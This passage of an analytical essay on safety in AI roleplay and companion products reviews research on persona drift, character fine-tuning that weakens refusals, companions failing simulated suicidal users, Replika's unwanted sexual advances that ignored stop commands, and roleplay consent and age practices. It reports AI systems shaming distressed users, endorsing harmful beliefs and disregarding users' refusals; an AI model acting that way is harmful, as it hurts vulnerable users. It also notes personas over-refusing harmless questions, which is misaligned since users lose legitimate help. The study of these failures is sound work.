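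Part of the difference comes from how unsafe behaviour was counted. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored one reply at each point in the conversation. Liao and colleagues counted a whole conversation as unsafe if the companion showed the harmful behaviour anywhere in it, which is more likely in a longer conversation. If every reply had the same 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-reply conversations would be unsafe (1 − 0.902⁷). The actual figure was much lower, so the rise doesn't show that later replies are more dangerous. The low figure doesn't show that they are safer either, since some scenarios may have been much easier to handle than others.

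The users also behaved very differently. In *Persistent Personas?*, they asked about favourite books and travel plans before the test question. Liao and colleagues told their simulated user which bad behaviour to look for and had it apply pressure, so a longer conversation also meant more pressure. If a model resists four requests and gives in to the fifth, the user's persistence is a simpler explanation than drift.

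The kind of harm tested may also matter. Developers directly train models to refuse to explain how to hurt someone, so a character who fades into the assistant should get better at refusing. Companion tests also look for control, manipulation and disregard for the user's feelings, and a character could become more possessive in the same conversation in which it becomes more careful about weapons. Liao and colleagues also didn't test the same models without a character, so their figures can't be used to tell how much of the risk came from the persona.

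A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Testers would hold the same long conversations with a model playing Luca, the invented mafia boss, and with the same model without a character. In some conversations the user would be neutral, and in others the user would push for jealousy. Testers would score each reply and ask fixed safety questions in copies of the conversation, so that the questions didn't affect later replies. If Luca became more jealous only with the pushy user, pressure would be the likely cause. If he became more jealous with both users while the model without a character did not, the persona would more likely be the cause. With an open model, testers could also track Luca's position on the jealousy direction and the Assistant Axis to see whether the model was moving further into the character or out of it.

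## Whether safety training holds when a model plays a role

Even if that experiment showed that the persona made Luca jealous, the mafia boss archetype might not be the cause. Most of the examples developers use to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and treat people decently show the assistant speaking. The model may learn these habits as part of the assistant character, so that they weaken whenever it plays anyone else. A model playing a dentist would then lose as much of its safety training as one playing a crime boss.

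This explanation is the main alternative to the idea that a model fills the gaps in a character with the genre's usual traits. Both explanations predict that a cruel character will behave badly, so a kind character is the better test.

| Explanation | Kind character | Cruel character |
|---|---|---|
| The archetype supplies the traits | About as safe as the assistant | Less safe, in ways typical of the archetype |
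| Safety training weakens in any role | Less safe than the assistant | Less safe by about the same amount |

A kind character can still be unsafe, though. A loyal friend in fiction takes your side even when you are wrong, so a model that plays one well may agree with users when it should correct them. The archetype explanation predicts that a kind character won't threaten anyone, but the character may still give bad advice.

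Both explanations may be partly right. Lu and colleagues found that a model gave more harmful replies when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though both roles were equally far from the assistant persona. They think that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits. Whether it does would then depend on the role, and a model would lose a little safety when playing a kind character and much more when playing a cruel one.

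Researchers have studied this question since at least 2023, when Deshpande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a range of personas and found that some made its replies far more toxic. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) summarise early work of this kind as showing that negative personas made models significantly more toxic, while positive ones gave only limited protection. This difference supports the archetype explanation less than it seems to, because the assistant is already polite and a positive persona has little left to improve.

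At first, the personas that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested refused more harmless questions and also answered more harmful ones. A simple weakening of safety training doesn't easily explain this, because it should reduce refusals of both kinds of question. The models seem to have become worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

### Portraying harm and doing harm

To test either explanation, researchers must decide what counts as unsafe, which is harder in fiction. A character *portrays* harm when the harm happens to someone in the story, and *does* harm when the words affect a real person, usually the user, much as they would without the story. It often helps to remove the names and setting and ask whether the words would still work. A threat against an invented rival would then threaten no one, but a wizard's accurate instructions for making a poison would be just as useful.

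Suppose Luca threatens to burn down a rival's warehouse in a crime story the user wanted. The rival and the warehouse are fictional, so this is portrayal, even if a filter reacts to the threat. That judgment might change if the rival had the name of the user's real boss and the scene began to look like a rehearsal.

A villain who manipulates the user is harder to classify, because "you" refers both to the wife in the story and to the person typing. Luca is portraying a controlling husband if he makes the wife feel guilty for leaving the villa, but he is manipulating the user if he makes her feel guilty for closing the app to have dinner with her sister. The same plea not to go could do either, so a judge needs to see the surrounding messages.

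An insult in a story can also hurt the person reading it. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults who used roleplay companions. One participant vented to a harsh character, whose increasingly hostile replies made them angrier. The participant said the character stayed "in my head" afterwards and made them blunter with people who crossed a line.

A model playing a therapist can do harm by claiming to have a licence, even if it is kind throughout. In a scene about an invented patient, the claim is part of the fiction, but if the user asks about their own depression, it gives them a false reason to trust the advice. Both explanations predict this failure. Therapists normally have licences, so the archetype includes one, and the character can claim it only if the role overrides the assistant's habit of explaining that it is an AI.

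Automatic screening doesn't make this distinction well. In the second part of their research, Deng and colleagues had 102 adults chat with popular characters for a week on a test platform running GPT-4.1. OpenAI's moderation software screened the 17,305 exchanges, and two researchers checked the ones it flagged. Their example of harassment is a superhero agreeing with a user that rich people are "fat cats", and their example of violence is the manga villain Sukuna cheering a user on in an imaginary fight.

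The users with the fewest psychological difficulties had 24% of their exchanges flagged, compared with 12% or less in the other groups. This is not necessarily alarming, because the flags may mostly reflect how much people enjoy fight scenes rather than harm to users.

One flagged exchange is much harder to judge. A user in the most distressed group asked a persona of Walter White, the drug lord from the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and it chose death. The answer suits the character and concerns only his own fate. But the right reply depends on whether the user was asking about the series or about themselves, and the platform had no reliable way to tell.

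### Refusals after training on a character

*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of a small Llama model, each on a different character's replies. The original model refused 98.5% of 520 harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.8% on average. Results varied greatly between characters, so the average alone doesn't show that safety training weakens in every role.

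| Character | Harmful requests refused after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine, a wise ruler | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking, the physicist | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger, a horror-film murderer | 23.5% |

Queen Catherine lost a few percentage points at most, while Krueger lost more than 70. If playing any role weakened safety equally, these losses would be similar. The difference between the villains and the others is strong evidence that the character matters, though the kind characters' small losses could mean that playing any role weakens safety slightly.

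However, each copy learned from many of its character's own replies, and Krueger's were presumably nastier than Hawking's, so the experiment doesn't show that a model infers cruelty from a short description. The judge also counted only explicit refusals, so a Krueger copy that taunted the user but revealed nothing useful would look more dangerous than it was.

Zhao and colleagues also made no comparison with copies fine-tuned on ordinary text. They cite earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so Queen Catherine's small loss may have nothing to do with playing a role.

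### SaRFT

Zhao and colleagues also propose a remedy, *Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning* (SaRFT), which looks for the training replies most likely to damage safety and limits what the model learns from them. It has four steps:

1. Prompt the original model to play the character, and calculate how probable it finds each training reply.
2. Repeat the calculation with a prompt that also tells the model to behave unsafely.
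3. Mark a reply as risky if the unsafe version favours it more than the ordinary character does.
4. Fine-tune on all the replies, but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour on the risky ones.

For a reply y to a message x, the test in step 3 is:

log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] > log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability of the reply under each version, and π_ref is its probability under the original model with no prompt. π_ref appears on both sides and cancels out, so the method marks a reply when it is more probable under the unsafe version than under the ordinary character, for example 0.03 against 0.02. It marked about 40% of Krueger's replies and 20% of Hawking's.

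The training then minimises L = L_CE + λL_KL. The first term trains the model to produce the character's replies, the second measures how far the model's probabilities on the risky replies have moved from their original values, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten characters and three sets of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the Llama model's average refusal rate from 95.1% to 73.0%, while SaRFT kept it at 87.1% without making the model worse at playing the characters. The drop was smaller for a model from Google's Gemma family, whose refusal rate fell from 98.1% to 91.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 95.2% with SaRFT.

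In a control experiment, the researchers applied the same penalty to randomly chosen replies, and the Llama model refused 82.9% of harmful requests. About 70% of SaRFT's benefit therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on any part of the text, and the rest came from finding the risky replies. This suggests that much of the average loss of safety comes from fine-tuning in general, even though the loss was much larger for Krueger than for Queen Catherine.

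This is good news for companies that fine-tune their own characters, because a crude version of the remedy already provides most of the benefit. But the tests only covered refusing harmful requests, so it remains unclear whether SaRFT would stop a possessive boyfriend character from isolating the user, which can happen without the user requesting anything harmful.

### Villains who lose their subtlety

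Safety training can also persist in a role and change how the model plays it. For *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues had leading models play 800 characters, mostly from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points for out-of-character behavior.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Heroes, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
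| Selfish characters | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

The score is 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T, where D is the total severity of the mistakes, M is the severity of the worst one and T is the number of times the character speaks. Severity runs from 1 to 5. The decline from heroes to villains is modest, about the same as the 0.6 points lost when the worst mistake is one point more severe. Most of the decline comes between the flawed characters and the selfish ones, so the models already had trouble playing characters who were selfish but not villains.

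Yi and colleagues also noticed that models often replaced manipulation with simple aggression. For example, in a scene between two scheming fantasy rulers, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages ordinary hostility.

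This is plausible, since developers train assistants to be honest. It also fits the scores, in which deceitful villains had a higher average penalty (3.54) than cruel ones (3.33). But loyal heroes had a penalty of 3.43, slightly higher than the 3.39 for manipulative villains, and safety training doesn't discourage loyalty.

The ranking of models is also mixed. The Claude models, which the researchers describe as strongly safety-trained, played villains poorly, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse. The study didn't compare any model before and after safety training. Convincing lies may be harder to write because the model has to track what each character knows, and villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection the researchers drew their test from. The results are reasonable evidence that post-training can distort a role, and weaker evidence that it explains most of the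 decline.

If post-training does distort roles in this way, it also adds traits that the character description doesn't specify. Luca, described as charming and calculating, might start shouting because the model avoids portraying calculation. Someone who saw only the shouting would probably blame the mafia genre. More training against deception could then make the problem worse. A model allowed to portray deception between characters might play him more calmly, though it would still need to avoid deceiving the user.

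### Companion roles and users in crisis

Deng and colleagues found that a character's role affected users' moods. They grouped the characters in their week-long study into four roles and had users report their mood with emoji before and during chats. Mentors and supportive friends improved the average mood in every group of users, by 0.25 to 0.75 points. With antagonists and romantic companions, the change in average mood ranged from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 1.17.

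The fall was among the most distressed users who chose romantic companions, and it could easily be chance. The largest rise was among users who chose antagonists, in a group of only ten people. So a harsh character didn't reliably make people feel worse. Users picked their own characters, so those who chose a romantic companion may have differed from the rest.

A study of users in crisis seems to show the opposite. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a model simulate six suicidal users in 20-turn conversations. The products tested included three Character.AI characters: a Bully, a Friend and a Therapist. A judge model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, several of which appear below. The last three columns give the average number of flags per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan.

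| Character | All conversations with five or more flags | Shaming the user | Endorsing harmful beliefs | Replacing professional care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 86.7% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 2.42 |
| Friend | 85.0% | 0.02 | 1.93 | 2.40 |
| Therapist | 92.5% | 0.95 | 3.62 | 2.18 |

The overall rates were high and similar, as the weakened-safety explanation predicts. But the role clearly affected the type of harm. The Bully shamed users, while the Friend almost never did. When users had a plan, the Friend endorsed harmful beliefs about twice as often as the Bully. A model might do this if it had learned that friends are supportive but had not learned when support becomes dangerous.

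The two studies don't have to conflict. Deng and colleagues measured how users felt, and a friend who agrees with everything can improve someone's mood but still fail them in an emergency. They also excluded volunteers with a serious current mental-health condition, whereas every simulated user in the crisis study was suicidal. A role that barely changes the total number of failures in a crisis could still matter a great deal in everyday conversations.

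The threshold of five flags also hides differences in how often products fail. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), two neutral companion characters on Character.AI gave harmful responses to a set of simulated users 35.7% of the time. If each of 20 replies independently had that chance of being harmful, 89% of conversations would contain at least five harmful replies. The studies used different users and definitions of harm, so this calculation doesn't reproduce the crisis result, but it shows how a product with a moderately high failure rate can look almost uniformly bad when long conversations are judged by this threshold.

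It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from playing a role. Liao, Lim and colleagues couldn't compare Character.AI's characters with the same model when it wasn't playing one. General chatbots without an assigned character ranged from 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82.5% for Grok 4.3 on the five-flag measure. Grok did about as badly as the companions even without a role, so the underlying model and the product's design could explain much of the difference.

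Neither explanation neatly fits the Therapist. It took the place of professional care about as often as the Bully did, though its archetype might seem to make this more likely. In one conversation it answered a suicidal man with contempt and blame. Unless its description asked for harshness, this contradicted its role, and the Therapist label may have made the insults worse by giving them some professional authority. The study's nine categories don't include claiming a licence, so the results can't show how often the Therapist did that.

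### Training a safe role into the model

If safety depends on which character the model is playing, a developer could try to build a safe character more deeply into the model. Pang and colleagues call this *safe-role internalization*. They had the model Qwen3-Max invent a kind, honest and polite person, then answer personality and values questionnaires as that person. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as meeting the neighbours after moving house, and refused a few hundred harmful requests in character.

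The researchers then fine-tuned other models on these answers without the description of the person, so the models had to learn the character as their default instead of following a description. If a model infers what sort of person gives such answers, training it on replies about neighbours should also affect how it handles a dangerous request.

For comparison, Pang and colleagues trained each model on an equal amount of ordinary conversation and plain refusals of the same harmful requests. The table gives the average unsafe rate across five sets of tests.

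| Model | No extra training | Plain refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| LRC 4B, pretrained | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, pretrained | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, post-trained | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, post-trained | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

The safe role worked better than plain refusals on three of the four pretrained models. It also left them more willing to answer harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Llama fully answered 54% of these, compared with 30% after training on plain refusals, but 54% is still low for a product people want to use.

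On the two post-trained models, plain refusals gave better average results than the safe role. Pang and colleagues suggest that such models already have a settled character, which the new one has to displace. Under a stronger attack, the safe role worked better for the post-trained Qwen 3, with an unsafe rate of 1.9% against 6.7% for plain refusals. But it raised the post-trained Qwen 2.5's rate to 28.6%, from 22.5% without any extra training.

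The comparison also leaves some doubt about why the method works. The safe character's refusals included moral reasons, while the plain refusals were more often standard phrases. Better refusals might explain part of the gain, even if the answers about neighbours contributed nothing. Training on the personality answers with the plain refusals would help to separate the two effects.

Pang and colleagues didn't test companion characters, which is the larger gap for persona products. They made the model's default character safer, but a persona product asks the model to play someone else. If safety training weakens whenever the model plays a role, the new default could weaken in the same way as the old one. If it persists, the model might give Luca the manners of a character the researchers designed never to offend anyone, making him a less convincing villain.

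Many companies can't fine-tune the model they use and can only add the safe character's description to its instructions. When Pang and colleagues did this with the pretrained LRC model, the average unsafe rate fell from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training the role into the model reduced it to 18.8%. A persona product would also have to combine that description with one for the character the user wants to talk to, and the two could easily conflict.

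## How roleplay communities signal consent

People played villains opposite each other long before language models did, and they found ways to make a scene frightening without upsetting the person they were playing with. These all rely on distinguishing the player, a real person who has to agree to the scene, from the character, who exists only in the story and whom the writer can make willing or unwilling.

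Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, are writing a mafia romance together by message. Ana's character begs to leave the villa and Ben's character locks the door. If Ana suggested this scene and is enjoying it, she has consented even though her character hasn't. In another scene, her character might fall willingly into his arms when Ana hasn't consented and wishes Ben would change the subject. Ben can't tell from the story alone what Ana wants.

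Players therefore need to be able to speak both *in character*, as the fictional person, and *out of character*, as themselves. Kieserman and colleagues note that people have long improvised scenes in text on sites such as LiveJournal, Reddit and Discord. Players commonly mark out-of-character speech with double brackets or the letters "OOC", or keep a separate channel for it. "Let me go!" is a line in the story, but "((can we skip this part?))" is a request from Ana, and Ben should answer it as himself.

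The distinction doesn't remove every risk. *Rhetorics and mechanics of player safety in the Nordic-American larp discourse* (Mochocki, 2020) examines live-action roleplay, or *larp*, in which players physically act out their characters. Larp players use "alibi" for the excuse a character gives someone for behaving badly, and *bleed* for emotions that carry over from the game into ordinary life. A player who agreed to a scene of humiliation may still feel shaken the next day.

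### Warnings on finished stories

Archive of Our Own (AO3), the large fan-fiction site, warns readers before they open a story. Under the rules in AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), writers must warn of graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape or other non-consensual sex, and sex involving characters under 18. They can instead choose a label saying that they have decided not to warn, perhaps to avoid giving away the plot. This label means the story may contain any of the four. A reader who opens a story after seeing its warning consents to reading it, even if the warning is that a character does not consent.

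Writers can also add their own tags, but AO3 doesn't enforce them. It chose only four required warnings as a compromise between what users most wanted to know and what a small team of volunteers could enforce fairly. Checking even these takes work, so the volunteers may close a report about an 80,000-word story if it doesn't say where the problem is. If a required warning is missing and the writer doesn't add one, the volunteers add the "chose not to warn" label and leave the story up.

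The required warnings leave out much of what makes a mafia husband unsafe. Jealousy, surveillance, control and sex in which a character's consent is only doubtful need no warning. A story in which a husband has his wife followed might therefore need none. The labels also mean "may contain", so a gentle story can have the highest rating. A developer who relied on them to sort training text would remove some harmless stories and keep some about possessive husbands.

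People disagree about whether a warning is enough. AO3 accepts any fictional topic if the writer labels the story properly, and holds users responsible for their own browsing. FIRE, a US free-speech group, reports growing calls within fandom for censorship, though it opposes such calls and may overstate them. A warning helps readers avoid stories about abusive husbands, but it doesn't address critics' concern that these stories make abuse look romantic to the readers who want them. A warning is also a weaker defence for a persona company than for AO3, because the company's own model writes the husband's lines.

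### Limits agreed before play

AO3's volunteers can check a warning against a story's text, but tabletop roleplayers make up the story as they go along, so they need to agree on limits instead.

The best-known method is *lines and veils*, which the game designer Ron Edwards introduced in 2003 in a supplement to his game *Sorcerer*. *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* (White, 2020) traces its history. A line keeps some content out of the game, while a veil lets it happen without description, as when a film fades to black. A group might draw a line at torture and a veil over sex. Edwards's rule for groups that get on well was that the most sensitive person draws the line.

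One weakness of discussing limits in advance is that people often don't know their limits until someone crosses them. A forum poster White quotes argued that these discussions also create "trenches", because players then avoid everything near the line, including material nobody would have minded.

People can also state a limit ambiguously. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, Stavropoulos recalls a comedy game in which one player ruled out non-consensual sex and then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant that she didn't want it to happen to her character, but the other players had reasonably taken the rule to cover everyone.

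### Stopping a scene

Stavropoulos created the *X-card* for problems that nobody predicted. It is an index card marked with an X that sits in the middle of the table. Anyone who is uncomfortable can lift or tap it without explaining why, and the group edits out whatever has just happened. In one game, a player who was trying to quit smoking became uncomfortable when Stavropoulos described a character smoking.

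Stavropoulos told White that he designed the card mainly in response to feedback from conventions, where people often play with strangers. Players there had raised concerns, and the game master, who runs the game, sometimes ignored them. The card gives every player the same power to change the scene. Stavropoulos often uses it on himself early in a game so that using it seems ordinary.

He also warns that agreeing to have the X-card on the table doesn't mean agreeing to everything that happens until someone lifts it. Some people won't feel able to use it, so "but you didn't use the X-card" is no defence.

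Larp players have used *safewords* since the 1990s. A safeword should be a word the character is unlikely to say, because "no" and "stop" may be lines in the scene. In one common system, "cut" ends the interaction and "brake" makes it less intense. According to Gnome Stew's *Are You Crying for Real or Just Pretending*, these tools come from a style of play in which players are expected to say nothing else out of character. A player who uses a safeword is therefore probably very noticeable.

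The main dispute is whether people use these tools when they need them. Bowman and Hugaas, in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, point out that players with higher status may find the tools easier to use, and that some people have learned to say yes when they mean no. A player absorbed in the role of an immortal vampire may also forget to check their own limits. White describes a player who disliked the violent end of a campaign but hadn't set a limit because it "felt like cheating". That player later became a strong supporter of safety tools.

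Some players are openly hostile to the tools. Critics quoted by White called the X-card childish and said that adults should just talk to the group. White notes that most of them were imagining a regular group of friends, while Stavropoulos was thinking of strangers at a convention. This difference explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why two people tore up X-cards in front of convention organisers.

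There is little evidence about how well these practices work. In the editorial of *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games*, Haarman (2025) writes that whether safety tools can limit harm is still an open question. Haarman also describes a player who avoided games that used the X-card because the tool itself distressed them. Other players were so desperate for a game that they put up with game masters they hated. The X-card wouldn't necessarily help a player who fears losing their place in the game.

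### Asking first

A safeword relies on the uncomfortable player to speak up. With the *OK check-in*, the other player asks first whether everything is all right by making an "OK" sign with one hand. A thumbs-up means continue and a thumbs-down means stop. A flat hand means "I'm not sure", and the other player should treat it as a thumbs-down. By Night Studios' *OK Check-In* advises groups to decide beforehand how to respond to a thumbs-down or a flat hand. At one larp, the recommended response was to offer to walk the player to an off-game room.

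Some larps require players to ask even earlier. At vampire larps in Berlin in 2017, players had to ask out of character before starting any violence, intimacy or blood-drinking. If the other player agreed, they discussed how to act it out and settled on the lowest intensity that anyone involved wanted.

Mochocki sees a shift over the 2010s, from expecting players to defend their own limits to expecting others not to cross them. Bowman and Hugaas, who took part in these debates, think the history was much less orderly. Many players complained that stopping to check on each other broke their immersion. For example, someone enjoying the role of a terrified prisoner may not want the guard to keep asking if they are all right.

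### When the other player is a model

Some of these tools should be easier to use with a chatbot, because a user can stop a scene without spoiling other players' evening or risking being left out of the next game. Groups that play online already send the X-card by chat or direct message, according to A5E Tools, a rules site for tabletop players. Software can also edit a scene more thoroughly than people can, because a program can delete the unwanted content from the text that the model continues, while players still remember it.

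The other player is harder to replace. The designer Meguey Baker told White that the original safety tool was noticing that your friends are uncomfortable. Ben might notice that Ana has gone quiet, put the role aside and ask her about it. A model has only her messages to go on, and it generates its out-of-character question from the same conversation it uses to generate the character's threats. After fifty possessive messages, even "Are you all right?" could come out sounding like Luca, the invented mafia boss.

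Ben also has a reputation to protect. If he keeps ignoring Ana's requests, she can tell their friends, and people will stop playing with him. Luca has no friends to lose, and he will be just as available to the next user. The company can lose customers or face a court case, but that happens too slowly to help someone Luca ignored tonight. Users can still feel social pressure without a second person there, because a character who sounds hurt can make them feel guilty about leaving.

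Training text may also include roleplay scenes but omit the signals of consent that accompanied them. Roleplayers often negotiate in private messages, and AO3 keeps its warnings outside the body of the story. If a developer copied only the scenes, a model would learn from many captives whose pleas are ignored, but from few of the messages in which their players asked for the scene. It might learn that a character continues after hearing "no", but not how players stop a scene.

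This is only a hypothesis. No published study seems to have measured how much of the negotiation survives in training text, or whether including it changes how characters behave. The inoculation experiments make it plausible, because explicitly asking for bad behaviour during training reduced how far that behaviour spread. To test the hypothesis, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same scenes, including the players' negotiation for only one. Testers would then ask both copies to stop, in and out of character.

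### Unwanted advances by Replika

Replika is a companion app in which each user has one character, and users had ways to say no to it. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examines what happened when they did. The researchers collected 154,315 English reviews posted on Google's app store from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the app, and human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

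| What the complaint described | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user objected | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic approaches used to sell a subscription | 11.6% |
| Failure of stop commands, downvotes or relationship settings | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 9.9% |
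| Roleplay that made the user uncomfortable | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 39.6% |

A complaint can fall into several rows. The relationship settings are the clearest parallel with lines and veils. One user chose "brother" to prevent flirting, and the character flirted anyway. Others typed "no" or "stop", or repeatedly downvoted the advances, with no effect. Some who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting also complained, because they had agreed to a romance but not to everything the character did. Users were signaling consent and its limits, but nothing in the product reliably made the character follow those signals.

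The study can't show how common this was. The 800 complaints are 2.3% of the negative reviews the researchers kept, but most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry. The researchers dropped reviews of more than 68 tokens to save money, though these may have been the most informative. They also checked the reviews GPT-3.5 flagged as complaints much more thoroughly than the ones it passed over, so they may have missed some complaints. They had no access to the conversations.

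The timing of the complaints suggests that the company's decisions mattered a great deal. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022. The paper gives the date as December 2023, but its data end before then. Replika had begun letting female characters send erotic selfies that September and extended this to male characters in December. Complaints fell after the company restricted erotic roleplay. Some users described receiving a blurred sexual photo followed by an offer to subscribe, which looks much more like a sales technique than the model filling in an archetype by itself.

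Namvarpour and colleagues recommend designing AI companions around *affirmative consent*, which requires a clear yes. That would suit users better than removing all sexual content, since Kieserman and colleagues found that users complained about too little of it as well as too much.

### One way to build it

Suppose an adult wants to play Luca's wife. Before the first scene, she fills in a form about content limits, marking being followed as "never", violence as "not described", and threats against her character as "ask me first". The software stores her answers outside the conversation and adds them to the model's input before every reply, so they aren't lost when the chat gets long.

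The form fails if she doesn't yet know what will bother her. Its wording can also fail, like the rule in the comedy game. Luca might keep to a limit against having her followed but still have her driver report where she goes. If the model applies the limit too broadly, it may avoid bodyguards, jealousy and most of the plot. It may also ignore the limit, as Replika did with its settings, so separate software should check each reply against the form before she sees it.

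If the form misses something, she can stop the scene with a button beside the message box. The software then replies in a plain voice, not Luca's. It deletes the unwanted part from the text the model continues from, though the company may need to keep a copy to investigate. She can choose a different scene or leave, and she doesn't have to give a reason.

The button fails if she is too upset or absorbed to press it. She may type "stop" instead, which could be her own request or a line of dialogue from Luca's wife. The safer response is to pause and ask which she meant, even though this will sometimes interrupt a scene she is enjoying. The company may also be reluctant to make the button prominent if it earns more from longer conversations.

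The software also checks for anything she marked "ask me first". If it detects a threat in Luca's next reply, it holds the reply back and asks her whether to continue, skip the scene or change it. If it detects 90% of threats and its mistakes are independent, it has an 88% chance of missing at least one in a story that contains 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). Making it more sensitive would catch more threats but also interrupt more harmless scenes, and she might start clicking "continue" without reading.

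Gradual changes are even harder to catch. Larp players recommend escalating slowly because it gives the other person time to object. But if Luca moves from concern to complaints to threats in small enough steps, the software may never flag a reply to ask her about. If it does ask and she agrees, she has agreed only to a threat in the story, not to Luca pressuring her in real life.

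## How roleplay communities signal age, and why a stated age is not enough

The consent form assumes that the person filling it in is an adult, but she could be 15 and nothing on the form would reveal it. Checking her age would solve only part of the problem, because a persona product involves three ages:

- The *user's age* is the real age of the person typing.
- The *stated age* is the one in the character's description. Luca's is 35.
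- The *portrayed age* is the one that the character's speech, behaviour and setting convey.

The user's age, the character's stated age and the age the character seems can differ in any combination. A 40-year-old novelist can ask a character described as a 15-year-old pupil about exams. A 15-year-old can talk to Luca, who comes across as 35. A character can also have a stated age of 22 but come across as a child, as NCOSE alleged of Ani. Users often play characters too, such as Luca's wife, and these characters have their own stated and portrayed ages.

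A safeguard based on the user's age, the character's stated age or the age the character seems to be does little about the other two. Checking users' ages would keep the 15-year-old away from Luca, but an adult could still meet a romantic character who seems like a child. Refusing every description with an age below 18 would block the novelist's harmless conversation and allow the 22-year-old character. A filter based on how old characters seem might block the 22-year-old character, but it would allow Luca, so it wouldn't protect the 15-year-old from a romance written for adults.

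### What roleplayers do

Roleplay communities usually distinguish the writer's age from the character's. A profile might say that the writer is 31 and the character 19. Potential partners use the writer's age to decide whom to write with. Groups that write sexual material commonly keep it in adults-only servers or channels, and many adult writers post a notice asking minors not to contact them.

Nearly all of this depends on people stating their own age. A moderator can remove someone who admits to being 15 but has little chance of catching a 15-year-old who claims to be 25. A notice asking minors to keep away works only on those who choose to respect it. Some groups ask for identity documents, so volunteers end up holding strangers' passports.

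Self-declared ages are somewhat useful. Blake and colleagues found thousands of self-introductions on Character.AI's Discord server by people who gave their age as under 18, so many young people will say how old they are when there is no penalty for it. Some of them would presumably have lied if their real age had kept them out.

Fan-fiction warnings deal with the character's age, not the reader's. A volunteer can check AO3's warning about sex involving characters under 18 against the finished story, which is much easier than checking a stranger's age. But the warning doesn't stop anyone from reading the story, whatever their age.

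### Second Life's child avatars

Second Life is a virtual world where people meet through avatars they design themselves. Some users choose to look like children, and most of these users are adults. The blogger Schultz (2024) points out that 13- to 15-year-olds can enter only through an organisation such as a school, and must stay in its private area. A user's age is therefore almost no guide to the avatar's age, and Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, has had to make rules about what avatars portray.

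Second Life has banned sexual activity involving child avatars since 2007, but not the avatars themselves. Second Life Wiki's *Child Avatar* cites an earlier company statement that there is nothing objectionable about having a child-like avatar. The ban applies when an avatar "appears to represent" a minor, and it covers text as well as images. Two consenting adults can therefore break the ban, whatever ages their profiles give.

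In May 2024 the company went further and banned child avatars from being fully nude or entering regions rated for adults, even if nothing sexual is going on. Linden Lab's *Addressing Your Concerns* (2024) describes weeks of internal discussion about how to balance free expression with safety. Part of the rule now keeps child avatars and adult material apart instead of judging what people do, so it requires fewer judgements about intent. The change also affects people who were doing nothing wrong. One resident complained of missing concerts, most of which take place in adult regions, and the company told them to come with an adult avatar.

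It is hard to decide which avatars are children. In its questions and answers about the new rules, Linden Lab declined to publish a list of childlike features, partly because a list would show people how to get around the policy. The company considers whether a reasonable person would think the avatar is under age, and what its user is using it for. Height, a slim build, gender identity and ethnicity aren't enough by themselves. An adult body scaled down to play a child counts as a child avatar, but affectionate nicknames between adult avatars don't matter unless somebody is playing a child.

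The company's staff want several verifiable pieces of evidence before they act, and the number of complaints about a person doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. They usually try to educate people first but remove them at once for severe violations. Anyone they suspend can appeal to a committee that excludes whoever made the decision.

This is a sensible way to judge portrayal, but outsiders can't tell how accurate it is because Linden Lab doesn't disclose the outcome of a report, even to the person who made it. A Second Life resident designs the avatar and decides how it behaves, so the company can fairly hold that person responsible. In a persona product, however, the model may have written every line that made a character described as an adult begin to seem younger.

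### Why a label can lose

A model treats a stated age as one more piece of text to weigh against the rest. The formula for the protective mafia boss also applies here and is simplest when written as odds. All the numbers below are invented.

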